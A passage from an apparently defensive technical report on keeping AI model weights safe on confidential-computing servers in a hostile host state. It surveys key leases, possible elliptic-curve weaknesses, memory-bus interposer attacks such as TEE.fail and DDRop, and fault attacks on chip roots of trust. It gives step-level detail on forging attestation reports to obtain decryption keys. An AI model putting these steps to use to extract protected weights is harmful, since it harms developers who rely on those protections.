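An owner can limit how long a server keeps running by issuing the key on a lease. The software in the TEE must then attest again at a set interval, for example every ten minutes, and it erases the key and the weights if the lease isn't renewed. Once the owner stops renewing, the service stops within ten minutes instead of running until the next restart, which might be weeks away.

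Renewals take little computing. If 10,000 servers renew every ten minutes, the key service gets about 17 requests a second. Sakurai's figures imply that verifying an Intel TDX report and checking the machine against the approved list takes about 20 milliseconds, so about a third of one processor core could keep up. Erasing is also fast, since a Rubin chip at full speed could overwrite its 288 gigabytes of HBM in about 13 milliseconds.

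The larger drawback is lower reliability. With ten-minute leases, every server stops if a cut cable or a fault in the key service lasts longer than ten minutes. To keep the servers running through a day's outage, the owner has to issue leases of more than a day, but the state could then also keep them running for a day after the owner stopped renewing the leases.

A prepared state can also get around a lease, because it controls whether the erasing program runs. The hypervisor can pause a confidential virtual machine at any time, as Asad and colleagues note, and AMD's design does not try to prevent this. If the state pauses the virtual machine with nine minutes left on the lease, the program never reaches its deadline, but the AI chip still has power and its HBM still holds the weights. The state can then take as long as it likes to carry out a physical attack.

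A timer inside the AI chip that wiped the HBM without waiting for the virtual machine would be harder to stop. The chipmaker would have to build it, and the state might still try to interfere with its clock. Without one, leases mostly limit operators who follow the rules and states that act hastily.

Cutting the power does not reliably erase memory either. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which takes a few seconds to leak away, and longer when the chip is cold. In 2008 a team led by J. Alex Halderman cooled memory modules to about −50 °C with cans of compressed air and found that fewer than 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. The team recovered disk-encryption keys from computers this way.

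On a confidential server, the same attack on main memory would yield only ciphertext, because the processor loses the memory key when the power fails. The HBM is a better target because it is unencrypted, but the state would have to cool it very quickly inside its hot, sealed package and then find a way to read it. The owner's software should still overwrite the HBM before a shutdown rather than rely on its charge leaking away.

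### Elliptic curves and the statement of 5 December 2026

Key release also depends on signatures that nobody can forge. Most attestation signatures today use elliptic-curve cryptography, which makes it easy to compute a public key from a private one but, as far as the public knows, infeasible to compute the private key from the public one. AMD's processors sign with a curve called P-384, according to Asad and colleagues. Intel's standard format for TDX reports uses the smaller P-256.

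In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government, but they named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and to move critical systems sooner.

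Outsiders had already begun to guess which algorithms were affected. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the agency asked them to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, but did not flag RSA, an older method. He concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that P-384 and RSA might do as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean a weakness far short of one that lets anyone read the traffic.

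This is still inference. Matishak and Martin (*Feds*, 2026) point out that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway. Garrett (*What do we do with keys?*, 2026) also suspects P-256, partly because the makers of Chrome and Firefox are moving away from it, but he has no idea what an attack would cost.

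If Valsorda is right, the consequences for attestation could be serious. A chip's public key is in the certificate that goes with its report. If a state could compute the private key from the public key, it could sign a false report on any computer, without opening a chip or touching the server. The owner's key service would then send the data key to the state instead of a real TEE. If the state could also compute the chipmaker's root key, it could issue false certificates for any ID on the owner's approved list.

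A host state may have cheaper options than exploiting a weak curve, because it already has the machines. Garrett estimates that it probably costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most to extract a private key from a TPM, a small security chip that many computers use for attestation. A weak curve would matter more to a state that can't physically open the servers, or that wants to attack many of them without anyone noticing.

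Owners can already protect the delivery of the data key against quantum computers. They control the virtual machine's key pair and the key service, so they can switch both to ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, with a software update. This should be the first priority, because a state can record an exchange today and break it years later. A forged signature would not let it obtain a key that the owner has already sent. Signatures are also harder to replace, because the chip makes them.

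### Post-quantum signatures in new chips

The largest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature method, produces signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for P-384. The extra size hardly matters for a message that a server sends every few minutes. The difficulty is in the hardware root of trust. A firmware update might add an ML-DSA attestation key to some existing chips, but the code that checks the firmware's own signature at startup can't be changed, so it will keep using the method it had when it left the factory.

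New designs for the root of trust include post-quantum methods. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) introduced Microsoft's latest version of an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products. This version supports ML-DSA and ML-KEM, according to the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. The standard for TPMs gained ML-DSA attestation keys in March 2026, according to Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026). Five months later, the group defined a "PQC-ready" TPM so that buyers can check sellers' claims, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026). But Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA.

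Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing and will drop its older SGX technology after the Diamond Rapids generation of server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The quoting enclave that signs TDX reports is an SGX program, so Intel will presumably have to redesign the signing step in any case.

The new methods also carry some risk. ML-DSA and ML-KEM rely on the mathematics of lattices, and on 30 November Anthropic published research on possible weaknesses in it. This research is separate from the findings Anthropic announced on 5 December. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. NIST (2026) assessed it and remains confident in its standards. Still, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic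 as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. A chip designer committing to a signature method for the next decade might therefore want to leave room for a second one.

New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but servers already in foreign data centers will mostly keep their elliptic-curve signatures until someone replaces them. Among these, an owner can prefer chips that sign with P-384 and refuse keys to those that use P-256. Neither P-384 nor the quantum-resistant ML-DSA protects against someone who extracts the attestation key from the chip, because a stolen key produces valid signatures under any algorithm.

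## How has confidential computing been broken by people with access to the machine?

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted from a fully updated Intel server a key that is used to authenticate attestation reports, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Without opening the processor, they recorded the encrypted traffic between it and its main memory and worked out the key from patterns in the ciphertext. Their attack, TEE.fail, is one of five since late 2024 that go through the memory modules, which anyone can reach by opening the server's case.

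### What server processors gave up to protect more memory

Intel's original SGX, which ran on ordinary PCs, had two protections that its server successors lack. It mixed a changing value into the encryption at every write, so writing the same data twice produced two different ciphertexts. It also guaranteed freshness, meaning the processor could tell if memory returned an old copy of the data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) calls the server design a step back. Intel made the change to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

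The older protections need counters and check values for every small block of memory. If these took up 25% of memory, as they did in the old SGX, they would fill about 250 gigabytes of a terabyte, and one read could trigger several more.

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory without counters. They mix only the address into the encryption, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all use this deterministic encryption, and none of them guarantees freshness.

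### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address and writes it four times. The ciphertexts here are made up.

| Write | Answer | Deterministic encryption | Random encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 7K | 7K |
| Second | Yes | Q2 | M4 |
| Third | Yes | Q2 | X9 |
| Fourth | No | 7K | B3 |

If four yes-or-no answers are encrypted deterministically, someone watching the wires might see 7K, Q2, Q2, 7K. Without breaking the cipher, they can tell that the first and fourth answers match, and that the second and third do too. If they can guess one answer, they know all four. Random encryption prevents this by hiding which answers match.

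A secret key has far too many possible values to guess all at once, but software often handles it in small pieces. The signing software that Chuang and colleagues attacked works through a secret number a few bits at a time, picking an entry from a table for each piece. If a piece has four bits, the table has only 16 entries. An observer who can recognize the encrypted form of each entry can see which one the software picks. After 64 picks, the observer has a 256-bit number and can use it with the finished signature to calculate the key, so the researchers had to watch the server sign only once.

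The weights are much harder to read this way. The cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight 16-bit weights, and the same eight weights produce different ciphertext at every address. The attacker has no short list of likely values to match them against. But a state that gets the right key can decrypt the copy of the weights on the disks, so it doesn't need to read them in memory.

Without freshness checks, an attacker can also restore old data to memory. Suppose a location in memory first holds the setting "debugging allowed", and the processor later overwrites it with "debugging forbidden". Someone who saved the first ciphertext can put it back without being able to read it. It decrypts correctly because it was once genuine, and the processor can't detect that it is out of date.

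### Five attacks through the memory modules

All five attacks assume that the attacker controls at least the server's operating system or hypervisor and has brief physical access to its memory modules. A host state that has taken over a data center has both. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Protection attacked | Memory | Equipment | Main result | Makers' response |
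|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 and DDR5 | Under $10 | Faked attestation reports, backdoors in protected virtual machines | Firmware fix |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Altered and replayed protected memory | Out of scope, no fix |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation key | Out of scope |
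| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel certification key, forged reports | Out of scope, no fix |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read protected memory and forged a measurement on Intel TDX | Advance notice; makers already exclude interposers |

BadRAM needs no interposer. Each memory module stores a record of its own size, and BadRAM changes that record so that the module appears larger than it is. Two addresses then point to the same physical memory, so an attacker can use one to overwrite data that the processor protects under the other. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers could fake attestation reports and put a backdoor into any virtual machine that SEV protected. AMD responded with the startup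 test for doubled addresses that its attestation reports now include.

Some of the same researchers then got around that test with Battering RAM. Their interposer behaves normally during startup, so the server passes, and then the interposer redirects protected addresses to places the attacker chooses, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven, the university that led the work, says the attack leaves no trace and software can't easily fix the weakness. It names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker might get access.

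WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, without altering it. The Georgia Tech and Purdue team first used WireTap to read keys from SGX on DDR4 servers, then extended the method to DDR5 with TEE.fail. Until then, vendors of TEE-based services had often dismissed such attacks as laboratory work. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). They got the price below $1,000 by buying outdated instruments second-hand. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A price of $170,000 would never have deterred a state, so the lower price matters mainly because it lets a state equip many teams and practice on many servers.

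TEE.fail also worked on AMD's newest processors. AMD had added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature didn't stop the attack because an interposer doesn't go through the hypervisor. The attack extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai notes that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, which exposes them to this kind of attack.

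DDRop is the most serious of the five attacks for an owner of weights. The redirecting trick behind Battering RAM doesn't work on DDR5, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness protection in another way. Its interposer drops chosen writes, so the old data stays in memory and the processor later reads it as if it were new. TEE.fail has to slow the memory down, which an owner might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes and do everything else in software.

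On Intel TDX, the team used dropped memory writes to corrupt the tables that decide which virtual machine may use which memory. Their own virtual machine could then reach any address in the server's memory. They switched a victim virtual machine into debugging mode, which worked in about half of attempts. They then copied its memory unencrypted and put the original data back. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

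TDX has an optional stronger setting called cryptographic integrity. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read the victim's memory only under the default setting, so an owner should insist on the stronger one. Even with cryptographic integrity on, however, the researchers could start their own virtual machine with any backdoor they liked and overwrite its launch measurement with that of an approved machine. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

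### Why the makers will not fix most of this

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It takes the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). Intel likewise says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position on such attacks.

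These replies are consistent with the threat models both companies had already published, and they may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a cloud company's well-guarded data center. They are much less useful to anyone who bought the technology to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues found many such buyers among blockchain services, where anyone can join with a server in any building as long as it passes attestation. An AI developer whose servers are in a host state is in a similar position.

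AMD has released fixes for at least one physical attack that it considered outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack, which lets an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD released the fixes as an extra layer of defense. It probably treated this attack differently from other physical attacks because firmware could fix it. By contrast, Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

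### From a forged report to the weights

The most important key that TEE.fail extracted was Intel's provisioning certification key. Each processor has its own, and Intel signs a certificate for it. This key certifies the attestation key that the quoting enclave uses to sign reports. With it, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they wanted on any computer.

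A host state could use the same method to get an owner's weights. It would copy the encrypted weights from the disks, extract a certification key from a server, and set up an ordinary, unprotected computer. That computer would request the data key from the owner's key service and answer the service's challenge with a forged report containing the approved measurements and the state's own public key. Because the report's signatures lead back to Intel's root key, the service would encrypt the data key for the state and send it.

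The owner's log looks normal. Once the state has decrypted the data key, an ordinary processor core can decrypt a terabyte of weights in a few minutes, at several gigabytes a second. The state doesn't need access to an AI chip or to the unencrypted weights in its HBM. As long as the owner keeps trusting that certificate, the state can also fetch the key to the next model.

A list of approved processors only forces the state to attack a listed server instead of a spare one. The listed servers are also in its territory, and the attestation report it forges after the attack will carry an approved processor's ID.

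Better attestation would not be enough either. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain service that shares one master key among all its servers, without using Intel's certification key. They read a private key from the service's protected program and used it to obtain the master key. The data key for a set of weights also sits in main memory while the server loads a model. With DDRop, the state could take that key from a victim's memory or have the owner send it to a backdoored virtual machine with a false measurement. That virtual machine would run on a genuine listed processor, so checking the processor's ID would not reveal the attack.

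The state has to switch the server off to install an interposer, and the owner sees the restart. But an owner with thousands of servers abroad would have trouble telling that restart from routine maintenance.

### The NVIDIA chip itself

TEE.fail defeated Confidential Computing from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA as customers use it. It did not break the NVIDIA chip itself. The team took a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own machine. Two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

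The borrowed report worked because the customer relied on the Intel processor to connect the two machines. A genuine confidential virtual machine would have requested a report from the AI chip beside it. The forged one could send any chip's report, and the customer could not detect the swap from the evidence.

The researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip, decrypt the link between the processor and the chip, or read the chip's HBM in any of the five attacks. The interposers fit between a processor and a memory module in a slot, but HBM has no slot because it is in the same package as the chip.

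This strengthens the case for the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic in which only the AI chip receives the key. A state using TEE.fail or DDRop would then completely control the processor but still see only ciphertext. To read the weights, it would have to attack the AI chip's package, which is much harder. Until NVIDIA offers such a design, the weights depend on the security of the processor's main memory, where all five attacks took place.

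### Software attacks and their patches

Other researchers have broken confidential computing without touching the hardware. *Fabricked*, which a team at ETH Zurich made public in April 2026, attacks the way AMD's processors set up their protection at startup. A network inside the processor, called the Infinity Fabric, carries data between the cores, the memory and other devices. AMD lets the motherboard's firmware configure part of this network, although AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. Malicious firmware can skip the step that locks the configuration and misdirect the security processor's writes. The table that records which virtual machine owns which memory is then never filled in correctly, yet the server reports that everything is in order.

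According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the Fabricked attack worked every time. It let the hypervisor read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. It achieves much of what DDRop does, but without an interposer.

AMD, however, could fix this flaw. The team reported it in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, months before the attack became public. It also lists the version numbers that a repaired server shows in its attestation report. An owner can refuse to send keys to any server with a lower number, so a state that keeps the old firmware can't get them. A new firmware version also comes with a new attestation key, as Sakurai notes, so a key stolen under the old version loses its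 value. Updates don't help against TEE.fail, because the state can extract the new key after each one.

*Mior* (2026) describes how the ETH Zurich team corrupted the Infinity Fabric's routing again after an earlier patch. This time they sent the security processor's reads and writes to a device they controlled instead of to memory. The startup checks passed, but the protections were again missing.

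In November, The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reported *Mior* together with another software attack, *SKYFALL*, which reads traces of a virtual machine's data left in the processor's cache. AMD had dated its first fixes for both to 12 August but planned to give server makers the platform firmware for *Mior* only in December. In January, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center had disclosed StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. That makes four published software attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026.

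Intel has also issued repeated fixes. In August 2026, it released more firmware updates for its TDX module, the trusted program that manages confidential virtual machines. One of the flaws they addressed could have let an attacker who already had privileged access gain further privileges and obtain protected information.

Patches protect an owner only from flaws that somebody has reported. A state that found the *Fabricked* flaw by itself in 2024 would have had no reason to tell AMD, and could have read protected memory for more than a year. An owner can't rule out that a state knows of another unreported flaw now.

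### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

AI models have made it easier to search for flaws like these. In 2025, Google's engineers spent five months reviewing two newer features of TDX with Intel's researchers, using manual review, their own tools and ordinary AI models such as Gemini. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that they found five vulnerabilities and 35 further weaknesses or possible improvements. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) presents the review as Intel's way of testing a technology that other protections depend on.

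A state can run the same kind of search. It needs only one flaw, and it has its own servers to test on. But the makers have the full design and can search before they sell anything, and each fix removes a flaw from every server that installs it. Since the firmware that matters is fairly small, the makers could plausibly find and fix every flaw before attackers give up. This is less likely for processors already in use, where flaws in the silicon may be impossible to repair completely.

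AI-written proofs could strengthen the defense further. A proof of correctness shows that a program does what its specification says for every possible input, and a simple checking program confirms each step. Such a proof used to take specialists years even for a small program, but AI models can now write many of them. For the TDX module or AMD's security firmware, a proof could rule out whole classes of bugs, including ones nobody has thought to look for.

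But the proof holds only under the assumptions in its specification. The attack in *Fabricked* depended on hostile motherboard firmware interfering with the routing inside the chip. A proof about the security processor's code that assumed writes to memory arrive would not have revealed the flaw. The proof would have had to include the Infinity Fabric and treat its settings as the attacker's choice. A chipmaker could do that, but an outsider who lacks the design can't.

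DDRop shows the limit of software verification most clearly. When Intel's trusted firmware creates a new memory table, it writes empty entries to clear out whatever was there. The firmware does this correctly, and a proof would confirm it, but DDRop makes those writes disappear on their way to the memory module, so the old contents remain. Better verification can stop attacks that exploit software bugs, but it can't stop this one, because the code has no bug for AI to find or a proof to rule out.

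### Better memory encryption

A lasting fix requires changes to the processor. Randomized encryption would stop WireTap and TEE.fail, because the same value would no longer encrypt to the same ciphertext each time. Freshness checks would stop BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop, because the processor would detect old data. The old SGX had both protections, so engineers know that the design works.

The objection to a hardware fix is the overhead of protecting a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that combining large memories with the older guarantees needs further research. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix, partly because Intel dropped the PC version of SGX over its performance.

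Slowing main memory with extra checks would matter less for AI servers than for the cloud in general. A database reads main memory constantly, so every extra check would slow it down. During inference, the AI chips read the weights from their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and main memory is mostly used for loading and coordination. If checks made main memory 30% slower, loading a model would take a little longer, but the chips would generate text at nearly the same speed.

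A processor could also apply random encryption and freshness checks to only a small region of memory, which might provide much of the protection with less overhead. The old SGX could protect 512 megabytes, which is far too small for a model but ample for keys, memory tables and the program that signs reports. With these in the protected region, TEE.fail could no longer read the certification key, and DDRop could no longer corrupt the tables. The owner's software would have to keep the data key there too. Encrypted weights in ordinary memory would still lack freshness checks, but a state that could only put old ciphertext back would not learn the weights by doing so.

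Either change would take a new generation of processors, and Intel and AMD have little reason to design one while they treat the attacks as out of scope. The largest AI developers and cloud companies buy a large share of the servers, so they might be able to give Intel and AMD a reason.

### Vouching for the building

Until then, most proposed repairs are checks meant to show that a server is somewhere safe. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain services began adopting such checks after learning of TEE.fail.

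Several independent organizations jointly run the Proof of Cloud Alliance's signed registry of processors and their locations. According to Sakurai, registering a server can involve members visiting to see the machine in person, or a radio tag that shows tampering. A majority of the members must then approve the entry. A related proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, ties the attestation report to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Each check with a physical TPM takes roughly half a second, and the proposal adds the TPM's weaknesses to those of the processor.

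TEE Anchor, Sakurai's scheme of certificates for processor IDs, is simpler than Proof of Cloud. The organization that runs the servers needs nobody else's approval, and it can revoke a certificate at once instead of waiting for Intel or AMD to react. TEE Anchor suits a customer who already trusts one organization, whereas Proof of Cloud is for participants who don't trust one another.

These defenses should all work well against a thief with a server at home. The thief can extract a key and forge reports, but the ID still identifies the machine. The defenses fail when the attacker's side owns the building.

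Suppose members of the alliance visit a data center in March and register a server there. In April, the host state orders the technicians to switch it off, install an interposer and report a faulty memory module. The server stays in the same rack, with the same processor and ID. Proof of Cloud, the cloud company's certified TPM and TEE Anchor would all correctly confirm that it is in the registered building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by a government or the police among the ways to install DDRop.

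TEE Anchor makes the organization responsible for its own guards and suppliers. An organization in a host state can't fulfill that responsibility when the threat is its own government.

The checks still limit the state to attacking the registered servers, and it has to restart a server to attack it. The owner could require a trusted inspector to visit after every restart, but then servers would stay out of service after each power failure until the inspector arrived, and the host state could still turn the inspector away.

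## Can the keys inside a chip survive an attacker who opens it?

The interposer attacks work because processors keep valuable data in main memory. If Intel and AMD fixed that, a host state would have to extract secrets that never leave the chip, especially the one from which a processor's attestation keys are derived. Chipmakers have tried for decades to hide such secrets from the chips' owners, mostly in smart cards, game consoles and phones. Their record is the best public evidence of how long a server chip might protect its secrets.

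### How chipmakers build a root of trust

A hardware root of trust combines unchangeable boot code with a secret unique to each chip. A small security processor usually handles both. In AMD's server chips, this processor starts before the main cores.

The factory builds the boot code into read-only memory. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021), AMD's boot code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a hash in the boot code. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the next program, which then checks the one after that. A host state can rewrite the flash chip, but any program it substitutes will fail the check. If the boot code has a flaw, AMD can't repair the chips it has already sold.

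The secret is usually in fuses, tiny links that the factory permanently breaks to record a 0 or a 1. Setting an antifuse creates a connection instead. Other chips derive a key from manufacturing variation, using a physical unclonable function. When the power comes on, each cell in a block of memory settles at 0 or 1 depending on minute differences between its transistors. The pattern is nearly the same every time, so the chip can correct the few errors and compute a key from it. An attacker then finds no stored key while the power is off, but the key still passes through the circuits whenever the chip uses it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues also note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that this kind of function does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

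AMD's processors derive their attestation key by hashing the fused secret repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. The maximum firmware version is 255, so at version 10 the boot code hashes the secret 245 times and uses the result to make the key. Someone who breaks version 10 and steals this result can hash it once more to get the value for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 11. A firmware update therefore gives the chip a key that the thief does not have. But a thief who gets the fused secret itself can compute the key for every version, including those that AMD has not yet released.

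### Ways into a chip

The table gives the main classes of physical attack. Most of the costs and chip counts are rough estimates.

| Attack | What it does | Equipment | Skill | Chips ruined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault | Makes the chip skip or garble an instruction by briefly disturbing its power supply | From about $40 | Months to develop, hours to repeat | Often none |
| Electromagnetic fault | Disturbs one area of the chip with a pulse from a small coil | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Much the same | Often none |
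| Laser fault | Disturbs a few transistors with a flash of light | Thousands of dollars if homemade, far more if bought | Exposing the silicon without breaking it | Several, for practice |
| Fuse imaging | Shows which fuses the factory set | Up to a few million dollars, or rented by the hour | Specialist laboratory | Several, usually including the target |
| Probing | Picks up signals from wires inside the running chip | Similar to fuse imaging | Specialist laboratory that knows the circuit | Perhaps dozens |
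| Circuit editing | Cuts or adds wires inside the chip | Similar to fuse imaging | Specialist laboratory that knows the circuit | Perhaps dozens |

Fault attacks bypass the software's checks. The boot code normally stops when a signature is wrong, but if a fault makes the chip skip the instruction to stop, the attacker's program runs and may be able to copy out the secrets. Finding the right moment to cause the fault can take thousands of attempts, but a cheap controller can make about 1,100 an hour automatically, and the chip usually survives.

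An attacker using imaging and probing reads the secret from the silicon, so even flawless boot code doesn't help. O'Gara and colleagues write that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, the main tools for this work, are getting cheaper. Chip factories use the same methods to find defects, so a state with a semiconductor industry already has the machines and people trained to use them.

### Smart cards and phones

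Smart cards were among the first mass-market chips designed to keep a secret from the person holding them. According to Buhren and Krachenfels, modern ones commonly have circuits that detect voltage faults. In 2010 the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he had read data inside an Infineon security chip from a family also used in smart cards. It took him about six months of work to open the chip and tap its wiring with a fine needle. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible but that few people had the skill.

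Certification has not reliably caught such weaknesses. In 2024 the French company NinjaLab extracted secret keys from Infineon chips in security tokens by measuring their radio emissions with equipment that cost about €11,000. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security evaluations.

Phone makers put a separate security processor in each phone to protect its encryption keys and limit guesses at the PIN. In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published a flaw in the boot code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not fix it in phones already sold. The flaw alone did not reveal the keys in the security processor, so having a separate processor was worthwhile.

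PC makers have had more trouble copying this design. The security processors in many PCs keep their count of wrong PIN guesses on a separate flash chip. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein et al., 2026) shows that voltage faults can make flash chips from Winbond, the leading maker, leak the key that protects this count. An attacker with the key can keep resetting the count, which cuts the longest time needed to guess a six-digit startup PIN from 19 years to 20 days. None of the companies told about the underlying flaws has committed to fixing them.

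### Consoles, a microcontroller and a server processor

The time to the first public break varies widely, even among chips whose makers took security seriously.

| Device | Released | First public break of the root of trust | Method | Known cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2026, after about 12 years | Two voltage faults | Up to millions of attempts |
| Nintendo Switch, with NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip | March 2017 | April 2018, after about 13 months | Software flaw in the boot code | Almost no equipment |
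| AMD Zen 3 server processor | March 2021 | August 2021, after about 5 months | Voltage fault | About $42 in parts |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350 | August 2024 | End of 2024, after about 5 months | Several kinds of fault, fuse imaging | Months of work for one winner |

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a chip can resist physical attack, though it was eventually broken. Its boot code contained only about 19 kilobytes of instructions, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. The chip also had no working debugging port and added random delays to make faults harder to time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes how the researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke in with an attack called Bliss. The attack needs two faults in the same startup, each with about a 1% chance of success, so about one attempt in 10,000 works even after long tuning. Microsoft can't patch the flaw.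 Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that the attack reaches the security processor, so an attacker can decrypt the console's firmware and games. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original version of the console.

The Xbox One took twelve years to break, which is longer than the useful life of any set of weights, but a paid team with a hundred consoles might have needed a year or two. Hobbyists had little reason to hurry, because from 2016 Microsoft let anyone run homemade programs on an ordinary Xbox One. The general method was also already known. Two years before the Xbox One went on sale, hackers had broken the older Xbox 360 with the Reset Glitch Hack, which TechSpot compares with Bliss.

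Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret from the antifuse memory of its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. According to the company's *Security through transparency*, nobody claimed the prize in the first month. The company then doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of 2024, and four entries succeeded.

Aedan Cullen interfered with the power to the RP2350's antifuse memory at startup, so the chip misread its own security settings and allowed debugging. After several months and many dead ends, Marius Muench used a voltage fault to start an unsigned program. Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and disturbed the signature check with a homemade laser system. The chip has detectors for voltage faults, but a flash of light does not trigger them.

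The security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to image the antifuses themselves. So far its method shows only whether at least one of two neighboring bits is set. Raspberry Pi therefore suggests storing each bit as either 01 or 10, which the method can't currently tell apart. It says an attacker might still be able to distinguish them with extra work on each bit. It also says the method probably applies to other antifuse memories, though IOActive has not yet tested them.

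Raspberry Pi had also hired the firm Hextree, which got past the protections with electromagnetic pulses. A later research paper, also called *Security through Transparency*, counts five fault attacks that succeeded despite dedicated countermeasures. Raspberry Pi paid all four winners in full and concluded that it had overestimated how well its fault detectors worked, how hard it is to cause several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack costs. A buyer who only reads the data sheet is unlikely to judge the cost of an attack better than the company that designed the defenses.

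### Faults in AMD's security processor

Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the kind of chip that protects weights today. They used a $30 controller board and a $12 flash programmer to disturb the power supply of AMD's security processor while its boot code was checking AMD's public key. When a fault succeeded, the chip accepted the researchers' key and ran their program. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server processors that then supported confidential virtual machines. Preparing a processor of the newest generation took under four hours, and a successful fault then took 46.5 minutes on average.

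A host state could use this access to install altered firmware on the server that runs the owner's virtual machine and decrypt the machine's memory. The owner's attestation checks would still pass, because the measurement covers the virtual machine and not the altered firmware. The controller is small enough to hide inside a normal server case. The state could also take the fused secret from a processor and forge attestation reports on any computer. On the newest generation, the researchers computed valid attestation keys for every possible firmware version.

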